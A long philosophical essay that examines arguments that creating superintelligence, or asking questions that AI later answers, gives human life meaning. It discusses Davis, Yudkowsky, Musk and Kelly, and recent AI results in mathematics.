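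Musk's other statements in 2026 do not quite fit that reading. In July he said that in ten years humans would no longer be in charge of the world, as Novak (2026) reports in *Elon Musk Melts Down Over Perfectly Normal Questions in Wild New Interview*, but this was a forecast, not a recommendation. On 1 December an interviewer for Tablet magazine asked him whether being a bootloader would be a tragedy or a law of nature. According to a Chinese translation, Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he answered that digital intelligence would exceed biological intelligence millions of times over, but that humans should still remain as a last safeguard because nobody knows how robust digital minds will be. He also described his quarrel with Larry Page, who called him a "speciesist" for insisting that humans must survive.

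Musk seems to think that humanity may turn out to be a bootloader and that this could be a kind of success, but he still wants people to be around. Davis's argument is bolder because it is meant to hold even if the aliens find nobody.

### The argument in premises

Davis does not set out her argument formally, but it goes roughly like this:

1. The purpose of a species is whatever explains why it exists and is its most important contribution.
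2. Building superintelligence explains why human beings exist, and would be our most important contribution.
3. Such a purpose is the meaning of human life if it is cosmic in scale, personal to ordinary people, and good.
4. Superintelligence would affect the universe on a cosmic scale.
5. Superintelligence would be personal to us, because AI systems learn from human writing.
6. The superintelligence we build would be worth creating.
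7. Therefore building superintelligence is the meaning of human life.

Davis supports the second premise with an argument from chemistry. Carbon compounds are stable enough to last but still reactive, so life could begin with them in the early oceans. Computer chips could not have begun that way, because they need silicon with only one impurity per billion atoms, and no unthinking process could line up the hundreds of trillions of atoms in a chip. Carbon-based minds therefore had to come first and build the digital ones. Davis adds that if digital minds had come first, they would have had no reason to make us.

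The third premise explains why Davis thinks most secular answers have failed. "Helping others" is too small to give humanity a place in the universe, and "fighting entropy" is too abstract to comfort anyone. Religions succeed because they make everyday acts, such as praying or eating the right food, part of a cosmic plan. She thinks superintelligence could do the same without anything supernatural.

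### From a function to a meaning

Davis's model of a purpose without a designer is a finch's curved beak, which is for cracking hard nuts. The beak has this purpose because cracking nuts helped earlier finches with such beaks survive and have chicks with similar beaks, which is why the beaks exist now.

Nothing similar is true of people and superintelligence, since no early humans survived because they had built one. Our ancestors had large brains because these helped them find food, cooperate and raise children. Natural selection could not have favored large brains for what they might make possible much later. Evolution has no needs or wishes, though Davis writes of its "need" for digital minds and of an "evolution fairy" who wants to make them. Her chemistry shows at most that beings like us had to come before digital minds. It does not follow that creating them is our purpose, just as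 it does not follow that my great-grandmother's purpose was to produce me because she had to come before me.

The remaining half of Davis's definition is what a species in fact contributes. Over two billion years ago, bacteria began to fill the air with oxygen, and without them there would be no animals. This was surely their largest effect on the planet, but few people would say that it was their purpose or that it gave their existence a point. A computer's bootloader has a purpose only because a programmer gave it one.

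Even a genuine function may not give life a meaning. Davis raises this problem herself with a thought experiment that she attributes to Robert Nozick. Suppose we learned that aliens in a nearby galaxy had bred humans for food. This would explain why we are here and what we were made for more literally than Davis's story does, because the aliens would have made us deliberately. But Nozick was confident that most people would not accept it as the meaning of life. Nagel drew much the same conclusion from a similar case.

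Davis agrees, and she intends her requirements of scale, personal relevance and goodness to distinguish building superintelligence from being food.

The scale of our effect doesn't help the argument much. Even if the aliens ruled a thousand galaxies and got all their energy from eating us, we would still just be their food. As with Kahane's supernova, a large effect is not enough to give our lives meaning.

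Davis makes a more interesting point about human writing. Developers train the most capable AI systems on trillions of words, from the Bible and medical textbooks to Reddit posts. She thinks a superintelligence trained this way would carry small impressions of nearly everyone who has ever posted online, and much of what earlier writers left behind. But an alien who had eaten us would also carry something of each of us, and a machine could learn grammar from a widow's letters without caring about her husband. And most people who have ever lived wrote nothing down, so if the purpose becomes personal through writing, it leaves them out.

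The argument also doesn't offer the practical guidance that Davis wants from a meaning of life. If every casual online post contributes to superintelligence, a nurse who wonders what to do with her life learns only that she has already done her part.

So the argument depends mostly on goodness. But if the aliens who eat us were wise and happy and did a great deal of good with the energy, being their food would have excellent results, and I still doubt many people would call it the meaning of their lives. One reason is that the aliens are using us. Another is that being eaten takes no skill or effort. Building a mind takes both, so perhaps it could have value of its own, whatever the mind did next.

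### Two ways for the creation to be valuable

People who say that creating superintelligence would give history its point may mean that the creation would be a magnificent achievement, valuable for its own sake, or that the AI could go on to discover or bring about something good. If the value is in the achievement, the aliens need to know only that humans made the AI; otherwise, they also need to know what the Dyson spheres are for.

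Parts of Davis's essay suggest that the point of human life is the achievement of creating superintelligence. She clearly admires chips with more than 200 billion transistors, and compares making them to building a model of New York City on a sheet of printer paper, accurate down to a toy brick on somebody's floor. She also calls superintelligence our "signature cosmic contribution".

But her main argument is about what the AI will do. She thinks humans are unlikely to be the highest expression of whatever meaning the universe contains, because we are not the smartest, kindest, happiest or most creative beings that could exist. Our role might be "to create the greater minds that can go on to find it". She calls the AI's worth the "most tenuous" part of her case and says the final question is whether the superintelligence we make "will be any good", which suggests that making it is not enough.

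Davis's comparisons support the same conclusion. She likens us to immigrants who gave up their old culture at Ellis Island so that their children could have better lives, and to scientists whose work helped billions of people they would never meet. If the immigrants' children had died on the boat, nobody would say the crossing had still given their parents' lives a point.

For Davis, human history can have meaning even if humanity vanishes, but only if someone comes after us and does something worthwhile. Defenders of the survival claim also require this, and she differs from them mainly in allowing that someone to be a machine.

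She may well be right that better beings than us could exist, but that does not make us a step towards them. A village doctor can admit that far better doctors could exist without concluding that the point of her career was to produce one. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026) raises a related objection to the view that superior machines ought to take our place. He expects machines to surpass us in almost every ability that matters, but calls the inference that they must therefore take over "a non sequitur from hell".

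### The creation as an achievement

Someone who wanted the argument not to depend on what the AI does could build it on Bradford's account of achievement:

1. Difficult and competent work has final value, because it exercises the human will and reason.
2. Creating a mind that surpasses ours in every way would be one of the most difficult things anyone has ever done.
3. Nothing that happens afterwards can take away the final value of a finished achievement.
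4. Therefore creating superintelligence would have great final value, even if humanity died out the next day.

This argument is much better than the one about evolution. It treats the engineers as people who did something remarkable, not as a stage in another being's development, and it doesn't need a cosmic plan or a grateful successor. Its third premise, the independence claim, is plausible when people have fully reached their goal.

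But it isn't clear that they would have reached it. Hardly anyone wants to build just any superintelligence. Developers want one that cures diseases, or at least doesn't kill its makers. If it kills everyone, they have made a powerful mind, but not the one they intended. Davis also insists that a superintelligence would, by definition, act in ways that humans cannot conceive of. The less its makers understand what it will do, the less credit they deserve if it happens to do something wonderful.

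A supporter can reply that making a mind greater than ours would be an achievement however we describe it. Perhaps so, but an achievement can have real value that is tiny compared with the harm it does. A biologist could show great skill in designing a germ that nobody could survive. Even if her ingenuity had some final value, it would be grotesque to say that it gave human history its point.

The achievement would also belong to rather few people: the engineers, and perhaps the scientists whose work they built on. Unlike the early runners in Knutzen's relay, most people whose writing ends up in an AI's training data weren't taking part in a shared effort. They were writing for other reasons, such as posting a soup recipe to help people cook.

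The most serious problem with the argument is that its reasoning also applies to other achievements. If hard and skilful work can have final value whatever happens next, so can a mathematical proof, the first ascent of Everest and the campaign against smallpox. Human history would then have had a point before anyone built a computer. Creating superintelligence could be a great achievement, even the greatest, but it would be one of many that give human life a point.

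### Yudkowsky's interim meaning of life

Eliezer Yudkowsky made a very similar argument thirty years before Davis. He is now one of the best-known people warning that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, he recalls reading in a library copy of the book *True Names* that history would reach a point beyond which nobody could predict it, and knowing at once how he would spend the rest of his life. A few months later, in 1996, he published an essay called "Staring into the Singularity". According to Davis, he was seventeen, and he declared that building superintelligence was the "Interim Meaning of Life". It was interim because the superintelligence would discover the real one.

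Yudkowsky reconstructed his reasoning, as it stood by 1997, in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. The argument uses expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If life has no meaning, he reasoned, every outcome is worth zero, so that possibility adds nothing to the sum and we can ignore it. We should therefore act as if life has a meaning, although we don't know what it is. People have argued about this question for so long that it is probably too hard for them, so we need a superintelligence to answer it.

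He also answered the objection that a superintelligence might wipe out humanity. He argued that either wiping us out would be the right thing to do, in which case we should accept it, or there is no right thing to do, in which case the objector has no grounds for complaint. This leaves out the possibility that wiping us out would be wrong and the AI would do it anyway.

The young Yudkowsky missed this because he assumed, without noticing, that any mind that worked out what was right would necessarily do it. He later found other mistakes too. He had pictured value as a substance that a meaningless world lacks. But the possibility that life is meaningless drops out of the calculation because it makes all outcomes equally good, and it would also drop out if every outcome were worth 100. And since he thought he had dealt with that possibility, he saw no need to say exactly what he meant by "meaning".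 He eventually concluded that "you cannot manipulate confusion", meaning that a plan that works around a gap in your understanding can fail because of what is in the gap.

Yudkowsky seems to have changed his mind earlier than Davis's date of around 2005. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) already treated it as an open question whether a created mind would be benevolent or hostile, and described how to design a benevolent one. In *Re*, a December 2004 email to a discussion list, Yudkowsky (2004) counted his belief in the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences among his past mistakes. He admits in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that he is unsure of the order of events, let alone the year. *what does eliezer yudkowsky think of the meaning of life now* quotes a remark that anything from before about 2003 should be treated as the work of "a kid". One reader there still prefers the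 old view.

Davis says that Yudkowsky came to fear AI because he decided that nothing in the universe is intrinsically good or bad. But someone can think that human happiness matters a great deal and still doubt that every clever mind would care about it. Yudkowsky also hopes that artificial minds will flourish, which would be strange if he thought that nothing mattered.

### Davis's bet

Davis calls creating superintelligence a bet that human civilisation has always had a point. A greater mind may find that point if it exists, and if it doesn't, she says, "we did no harm by trying to find one." The second half of this argument is close to Yudkowsky's early argument and has the same gap, since it covers only two possibilities when there are at least four.

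| What is true | If we build superintelligence | If we do not build it | Would building do no harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing matters | Nothing of value gained or lost | Nothing of value gained or lost | Yes |
| Value exists and the AI pursues it | Perhaps far more good than people could achieve, though people may suffer or die along the way | Only the good that people can achieve | Not necessarily |
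| Value exists and the AI ignores it | The AI may destroy what is good and put nothing worthwhile in its place | The good that people can achieve | No |
| Value lies largely in human lives | A great loss if people die out or lose control of their lives | Human lives go on, with their value | No, unless the AI looks after people |

Building is certain to do no harm only in the first row, where not building is also certain to do none. That row gives us no reason to choose either, so the decision depends entirely on the other three.

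Suppose, using invented numbers, that if anything matters, a future without superintelligence is worth 100. Building an AI that pursues value would raise this to 300, and building in either of the last two rows would reduce it to 0. If the first row, in which nothing matters, has a probability of 40% and the others 20% each, building has an expected value of 0.2 × 300 = 60, and not building has 0.6 × 100 = 60. If the probability that nothing matters rises to 70% and the others fall to 10% each, both expected values fall to 30. Whatever the probability that nothing matters, building is better only if *p* × 200 is greater than *q* × 100, where *p* is the probability that the AI pursues value and *q* is the combined probability of the last two rows.

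Davis therefore needs a reason to think that an AI would pursue value. She argues that if anything really matters, the fact that it matters must be part of the fabric of the universe and "perceivable from many angles", so silicon minds should be able to perceive it too. Perhaps they would, but they might still not act on it, just as plenty of intelligent people commit fraud knowing that it is wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether a perfectly rational mind could know what is good and fail to pursue it. *David Chalmers' "The Singularity"*, a summary of the philosopher's paper, traces the disagreement to Hume, who thought that values are independent of intelligence, and Kant, who did not. Davis's hope is much safer if Kant was right, but the argument has lasted more than two centuries, and it would be rash to stake everyone's life on his side of it.

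Something can matter without being built into the universe. If the good things are mostly friendship, love and the enjoyment of music, they may depend on creatures with feelings like ours, but they are still real. An AI that replaced people could then search every galaxy for the meaning of life and fail to find it, because it had depended on those people.

Davis replies to the fear that an AI might turn the universe into paperclips, an example she takes from Yudkowsky. She thinks this would show that nihilism had been true all along, so we would have lost nothing. But a universe of paperclips would be evidence of the AI's goal, not of which goals are worth having, just as an earthquake that destroys a hospital does not show that the patients never mattered.

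She also allows that the meaning of life might be far beyond our comprehension, as New York City was beyond the ants that died when people built it. The comparison isn't comforting, because New York did the ants no good. If the AI's purpose were so strange that nothing we value counted for or against it, it would be hard to say what we meant by calling that purpose good. In *Could Anything Be Right?*, Yudkowsky argues that if everything about morality is open to revision, including how we would find out what is right, then "I don't know what is right" means no more than "I don't know what is wakalixes". We can reasonably hope that a wiser mind would correct some of our values, as later generations have corrected those of earlier ones, but only if we keep enough of our values to recognise a correction.

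The fourth row might turn out well if a superintelligence wanted to keep us. In October, Musk told his biographer Walter Isaacson that people could not expect to stay in control, but that an AI built to be curious and to seek the truth would find human civilisation worth studying, according to Huxiu's earlier *马斯克最新访谈* (2026). He compared us to chimpanzees in a nature reserve. That is better than extinction, but a superintelligence could find us interesting without caring whether we are happy.

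A supporter of the bet can still say that the second row is worth far more than 300. If a superintelligence could fill billions of galaxies with good lives, even a small chance of that might outweigh everything we stand to lose. This is the best reason to build superintelligence at some point, but a poor reason to hurry. An AI that ignored value would probably prevent anyone from building a better one, so the more the second row is worth, the more we would lose by failing. Davis doubts that even a perfect plan could ensure that creating superintelligence goes well for humanity. If she is right, the outcome she is betting on is less likely.

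The table also leaves out the option to wait. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Torres quotes, rejects a permanent ban on superintelligence but wants to give scientists the time and resources to learn how to make it safe. People who waited could still place Davis's bet later, with a better idea of which row applied. In his December interview, Musk was asked what people would live for once machines had solved all their problems. He replied, in Huxiu's translation, that we would find an answer when we got there, but could not look for one if we had already been eliminated.

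## Humans as askers of good questions

If machines solved every problem people gave them, people might still have the job of thinking up new ones. *With AI, Answers Are Cheap, But Questions Are The Future* (Kelly, 2017) argues that asking questions will be the human role in a world with AI. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired* magazine, drew the column from his book *The Inevitable* (2016), where he says that good questions are what humans are for.

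Kelly's argument is partly economic. For thousands of years it was easier to ask a question than to answer it, but search engines and AI are reversing this. A machine can give the same answer to any number of people almost for free, but each person has little time to think of the next question. So answers will become a commodity, while good questions will stay scarce and valuable. Kelly quotes Pablo Picasso's 1964 remark that computers are useless because they only give answers.

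He also thinks that we will never run out of questions, because every answer raises at least two more. We learned a great deal about the universe from telescopes and atom smashers, including that we don't know what 96% of it is made of. If so, the number of open questions grows as we answer them, which is a good reason to expect that there will always be something left to ask. But that doesn't mean people will do the asking, since a machine that finds an answer may also identify the questions it raises.

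Kelly gave a reason for that in the On Being radio interview *The Universe Is a Question* (2018). He said machines are good at tasks where efficiency counts, but "so far" they are not very good at asking questions. Exploring is inefficient, he said, because it involves trial and error, failed prototypes and dead ends, and people are experts at wasting time.

For Kelly, a good question explores a "what if?", much as a discovery does. It leads to a good answer and to more good questions, and it opens up possibilities nobody had considered, such as new industries. He expects that the ability to ask such questions will be the sign of an educated person.

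He hedges the prediction, however, saying that asking will be the role of humans "at least for a while". He also assumes that humans will still exist. In the interview he imagines seven billion people and seven billion AIs forming a single "global superorganism", and he lists loving and chatting among the inefficient things people will keep doing. He doesn't discuss what our questions would be worth if we died out.

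### The claim that our questions would outlast us

Someone could extend Kelly's view to answer the worry about extinction. Even if machines replaced us, they might spend the next million years answering questions that people had asked. On Being's introduction to the interview comes close to this when it says that asking good questions "will remain the most important contribution of our species", but it describes a world that still has people in it.

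In his spring 2026 essay *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis imagined that an AI company would soon prove the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics, in two million lines of computer code. Mathematicians could reply that a human made the conjecture, that humans invented every concept in it, and that only humans care about it. Bessis calls this reply "profound and valid", though he thinks it would sound like sour grapes. But he is defending human mathematics to a living public, and does not say that the reply would still matter if everyone were dead.

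No one seems to have defended the claim about extinction in so many words, so the following argument is a reconstruction:

1. Asking a good question is a valuable contribution to knowledge.
2. People have asked many good questions, and nothing that happens later can change that.
3. Machines that outlive us will answer some of them.
4. Therefore humanity will have made a lasting contribution to knowledge, even if nobody is alive to hear the answers.

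This view is more modest than the bootloader argument, because it doesn't include the claim that humanity exists for the sake of anything. A stronger version is that asking is *the* human contribution, because machines can answer questions but can't come up with good ones. That version depends on Kelly's view of what machines can do, and people can now check that view.

### Answers have become cheap

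Kelly was right about answers, at least in mathematics. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) describes a test in which GPT models were asked to settle 200 conjectures. The conjectures were drawn at random, which avoids the suspicion that AI companies report only their successes. The models proposed counterexamples to 70 and proofs of 55. A language model's review upheld 84% of these, or about 105 of the 200 conjectures.

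On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 372 results at once, many of them on famous open problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) describes how this felt to people who had worked on the problems. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had been trying to prove one of the results, the Unique Games Conjecture, for as long as he had known her. Their nine-year-old son told her she had been "cooked".

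Another result answered a question that Aaronson had posed with Greg Kuperberg in 2007. They had asked, roughly, whether a quantum computer could efficiently carry out any operation if it could consult the right source of yes-or-no answers. Most experts expected the answer to be no, but it is yes. This is the division of labour that Kelly predicted, with people asking and a machine answering. Moshkovitz, too, thought mathematics might become "heavenly" for people with vision and creative ideas, since AI could check the ideas and carry them out.

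Many mathematicians drew a similar lesson. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Nicholas Williams is sad that solving problems no longer sets mathematicians apart, but says they also have to work out what the good conjectures should be. Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* describes the mathematician's role as judgement, which begins with "deciding what questions to ask".

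The October results show that AI can answer human questions, but they are poor evidence that it can't ask its own. OpenAI had a good reason to choose problems that people already cared about. As the computer scientist Boaz Barak explains in Windows on Theory's *Math after AI*, solving a well-known open problem is the easiest way to prove that a result is new and interesting. If an AI came up with a wonderful new question, it would be much harder to convince people of its value.

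### Why nobody tests the asking

The historian Dan Cohen noticed this gap in *Asking Good Questions Is Harder Than Giving Great Answers* (2025), where he recounts taking the history section of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 3,000 very hard questions for AI systems. Only 16 of the questions were about history, and four of those were about naval battles. He got one right. A year later, he reported that the latest models were about three times as good at the exam as their predecessors.

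Cohen complains that the exam tests only half of what a historian does. Good history often begins with a question that nobody had thought to ask. James Johnson's book *Listening in Paris* grew out of wondering why once-rowdy concert audiences fell silent. Another historian might ask why Isaac Newton wrote more about alchemy than about physics. An exam with an answer key can't test whether someone can think of questions like these.

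In February 2026 a group of mathematicians launched First Proof, which tested AI on ten problems from their own unpublished research. In a passage quoted by New Savanna (2026), they explain that research also involves coming up with a big question and a framework for tackling it. They tested only the last stage, finding and proving answers to smaller questions, because it is the easiest to measure.

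If nobody measures how well machines ask questions, we can't infer from their exam results that they ask badly. But the lack of a measure may also make them worse at it. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, point out that developers can train a model on proofs because a computer can check them. The motivation for pursuing a result is harder to check, so it is harder to train a model on. This explains the machines' weakness better than Kelly's remark about efficiency does, since a machine can explore many dead ends without getting bored. It also suggests that the weakness could disappear once someone finds a good way to score questions.

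### How well AI poses problems

Several groups have tested whether AI can ask good questions. In *Can LLM generate interesting mathematical research problems?*, Chen and Jiang (2026) define a good problem as one that goes to the heart of a subject or anticipates a new one, connects areas that seem unrelated, and is simple to state. They put these standards into the instructions for two GPT-5-series models. One proposed problems in differential geometry, the study of curved spaces, and the other criticised them until it approved them.

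The pair produced 665 problems. Some concern exotic spheres, which can be turned into ordinary spheres by stretching and bending, but not if the stretching has to be perfectly smooth. One problem is whether such a sphere can form the core of a certain kind of infinite curved space. Chen and Jiang knew of nobody who had studied that problem, and they judged many of the 665 to be new to experts and worth researching. They also found them "not so exciting", and none was comparable to the Poincaré conjecture, which occupied topologists for a century.

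That is a high bar, since hardly any human mathematician has posed a problem like the Poincaré conjecture either. But the people who judged the problems worthwhile had also built the system, and a problem's importance may take decades to emerge.

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave AI agents the research literature in four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 research proposals. They then compared the proposals with the papers that people published in 2026, so the test didn't rely on anyone's opinion of single ideas. In their ideas, the AI proposals overlapped with the human papers only 18% as much as the human papers overlapped with one another.

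This supports Kelly less than it may seem to. The proposals matched human papers much more often on the problem and the reasons for studying it than on the approach and the research plan. So the machines were better at finding people's questions than people's ways of answering them. A proposal that matched no human paper could still be good, because a machine might see something that everyone else had missed. To check this, Zhong and colleagues asked experts to rate proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The proposals that resembled no human paper received the lowest ratings. However, several of the six models were small and cheap, so the results may understate what the best systems can do.

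*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) describes a simpler test, in which eight models were given a piece of research and chose the most promising next step. They often preferred a direction that the human authors had not recommended. Their preferences were consistent, and different models tended to share them, so the models seem to have a taste of their own. Agreement with the human authors can't show whether that taste is good, because authors are often wrong about what to do next.

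Developers have only recently begun to build AI systems that look for great questions. According to *LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures* (2026), earlier systems tried to produce novel ideas or well-reviewed papers, and no one had designed them to look for problems of the highest quality. One researcher interviewed by Turing Post wants to build a model that proposes interesting questions to a second model that proves theorems, so that each improves the other. If this worked, people would take no part in asking or answering the questions.

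Barak warns that anyone who hopes AI is inherently incapable of posing problems is "bound to be disappointed". Klowden and Tao compare defining people by what machines can't yet do to the "god of the gaps", the practice of crediting God with whatever science has not yet explained, which gives God a smaller role as science advances. The evidence so far supports Kelly's hedge better than his headline. The best human questions are still better than the machines', but there is no sign of a barrier that would keep them better, and the stronger version of the argument about extinction depends on such a barrier.

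### Deciding what matters to us

Perhaps the human role doesn't depend on being better than machines. Braverman (2026) argues in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* that mathematicians have always had two jobs, proving theorems and deciding which theorems are worth proving. They could neglect the second job while proofs were hard, because anyone who solved a notoriously difficult problem had probably done something important. Now that machines can produce proofs on demand, people have to decide openly what they value.

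Mark Braverman, a computer scientist at Princeton, doesn't mind if AI learns to propose good questions. Machines can help us explore, he writes, but "a machine cannot decide what matters to *us*". He rejects the complaint that mathematicians are changing their standards to protect themselves. If somebody discovered how to make gold cheaply, nobody would accuse appraisers of cheating for lowering its price the same day.

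Braverman is right that no advance in AI could take this job away. Even if a machine could predict perfectly which questions we would find interesting, we would still be the ones who found them interesting. But his view shifts the human contribution from thinking of questions to choosing them. A mathematician who spends ten years on one of the 665 machine-made problems has chosen a question she didn't think of, which makes her role closer to an editor's than an author's.

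His view is also of little help with extinction. If people matter because they decide what is important to them, their role ends when they do. The mathematician Henry Wilton, also in Proofs and Prompts, says that open problems have the value that the mathematical community has given them. If that is all the value they have, a machine that settled one of our problems after we were gone would be answering a question that mattered to no one, unless the machine had come to care about it.

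That seems too strong. Mathematicians cared about the Riemann hypothesis because it would reveal a good deal about prime numbers, and other intelligent beings could care for the same reason. The marks of a good question that Kelly, Chen and Jiang propose, such as leading to further questions or connecting distant subjects, also don't depend on who is considering the question.

### Whether a question needs an answer

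Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis almost in passing. In an 1859 paper on the number of primes below a given number, he wrote that the roots of a certain function were very probably all real. He added that one would wish for a rigorous proof, but that he had put the search aside after some "fleeting vain attempts" because he didn't need a proof for his immediate purpose.

Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives a simpler version of the hypothesis. If each whole number *x* had a probability of 1/ln(*x*) of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm, there would be about 78,600 primes below a million. The actual number is 78,498. The hypothesis is that the error in the estimate for primes below any number never grows much beyond the square root of that number, which for a million is 1,000. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge,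 a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that the company's models had proved it. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

Suppose humanity had died out in 2025 with the Riemann hypothesis still unproved. It would be strange to call Riemann's question worthless, since people had developed whole branches of number theory over more than 160 years while trying to answer it. If he had written the question in a notebook and burned it, the question would have been just as deep, but hardly anything would have come of it. This suggests that most of a question's value is instrumental and lies in the understanding people gain by pursuing it, which can be great even if they never reach the answer.

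Asking may also have some value for its own sake. To state his hypothesis, Riemann had to see that the roots of his function controlled the primes, which was already a remarkable insight. Bessis makes a similar point about his own best work. The hard part was sensing that there should be "something like" a certain theorem and inventing the definitions needed to state it. After that, the proof was straightforward. But if a great question is valuable because stating it requires answering an earlier one, the contrast between asking and answering is less sharp than Kelly makes it.

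Kelly also goes too far when he says that "the answer to a good question is more and better questions." Mathematicians do judge results partly in this way. In The Star's *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026), Mohammed Abouzaid of the First Proof group says that they tend to assess a solved problem by the questions that arise from it. But if each question were good only because of the questions it led to, we would have Johnston's Ponzi scheme again, so at some point somebody has to understand something and be glad of it.

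### Whether anyone has to understand the answer

Bessis quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston's statement that "the product of mathematics is clarity and understanding" and not theorems by themselves. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) calls theorems the residue of the work. We know from the computer-checked proof that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but by this standard most of what people wanted from a proof is still to come. Aaronson expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can explain the ideas and reconstruct them for themselves, which will probably take years.

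The October proofs had the same shortcoming. Almost no human had understood any of them when OpenAI released them. Moshkovitz found the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture so badly written that she needed an AI to help her read it, and she compared it to something written by a person on psychedelics. She learned at once that the conjecture was true, as she had always believed, but she still had to find out why.

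If humanity had died out on 21 November 2026, the day after Alpöge's announcement, Riemann's question would have had an answer that nobody understood. This seems barely better than dying out in 2025 without an answer. Bessis would say the proof was meaningless, because the human brain is currently the only thing that can make sense of mathematics and appreciate its value. He allows that artificial minds may one day do so too. If they did, Riemann's question would continue to lead to new understanding after humans were gone.

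So the argument that our questions would outlast us depends on successors that understand mathematics and care about it, not just machines that give correct answers. The mathematician's proof depended on such successors too.

### A good question with the wrong answer

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly the same distance apart, say one inch. He conjectured that the number grows hardly any faster than *n*, and is at most *n*^(1+o(1)), where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as *n* grows.

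In May 2026 an OpenAI model proved him wrong. According to Aaronson's *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, it used algebraic number theory to construct sets of points with about *n*^(1+ε) such pairs, where ε is a constant of about 10^−38. This is a tiny improvement on *n*, since the extra factor, *n*^ε, does not reach 2 until *n* has more than 10^37 digits. Nobody will ever draw that many dots, so the answer cannot be interesting for its practical use.

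Erdős asked a good question even though he guessed the answer wrongly. Its value doesn't seem to have depended on his being right, and the same goes for Aaronson and Kuperberg's question. This supports Kelly's view, because it suggests that asking good questions is a separate skill from knowing the answers.

On the other hand, the guess had misled people. Marcus's *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines* quotes the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who notes that those who worked on the problem mostly shared Erdős's belief and so tried to prove the conjecture. The model looked for ways it could be false. Bloom says that AI often gets its most surprising results by persevering down paths that a human "may have dismissed as not worth their time". Kelly thought that people would keep the dead ends and inefficient exploring for themselves, but here the model did the exploring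 that people had been too efficient to do.

Like the mathematician's proof, Erdős's question might be of little use to minds that could have thought of it in a second. His contribution would then be to the people who learned from the question over eighty years, and the machines' later answers would add little to that contribution.

### Losing discovery as a source of meaning

For people alive now, the more pressing worry is that they will have nothing left to discover. In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman describes "fits of dread" at this prospect. He grew up admiring the polar explorers Roald Amundsen and Robert Falcon Scott. Amundsen reached the South Pole in December 1911. Scott arrived a month later, saw Amundsen's flag and wrote of having come "without the reward of priority". Lederman fears that machines will soon have made every intellectual discovery,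 leaving people no chance to be first.

His fear is no longer hypothetical. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Henry Yuen (2026) describes a "complicated mix of feelings" about OpenAI's results on a subject he had spent a couple of years studying as a graduate student, and which had led to some of his proudest work.

Lederman decides, however, that being first doesn't matter in itself. If we learned that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, we would not think Fleming's life any worse, because he still saved all those people. A discovery matters because of what it brings about, including the joy of making it and the understanding it gives. Some understanding, perhaps including mathematical understanding, is good for its own sake even if a machine reached it first.

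Asking could replace discovery for some people, and to some extent it already has. A mathematician who thinks of a problem on Monday and has a proof by Friday may find this more exciting than working for ten years on someone else's problem. But if she wants to ask what nobody has asked before, she is in the same position as Scott. Only one asker can be first, and machines have begun to produce questions by the hundred. If she doesn't mind whether a machine has already asked her question, she no longer cares about priority, and she might as well enjoy understanding the answers too.

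Leaving the answers to machines also poses a practical difficulty, because people usually learn what to ask by trying to solve problems. Bessis quotes the mathematician Peter Scholze, a Fields Medal winner, who cares most about finding the right definitions but says that nobody can find them "by pure thought". One has to work on problems until it becomes clear that a concept is missing. If students stopped doing this because a machine could do it faster, the next generation might have less to ask. The researcher Zhu Bin, who uses AI as a research partner, similarly observes in Beijing Daily that better researchers know better how to question it.

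Lederman finds only limited comfort in understanding what machines have discovered. He was trained to produce knowledge and grieves for that way of life, although he thinks people who grow up later may not miss it. He compares its loss to that of the dialects in the Italian valley where his wife grew up, which had a whole vocabulary for chestnuts. Few people there would go back to depending on chestnuts for food, but it is reasonable to be sad that the words are disappearing.

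Other people never cared much about being first to a discovery. Baez (2026), a mathematical physicist, says he has never tried to prove famous conjectures. He thinks about things that interest him but don't quite make sense, until he has a picture that does. Sometimes his ideas are new to the world, but more often he finds somebody has already had them. He is happy either way, because the world is making more sense to him.
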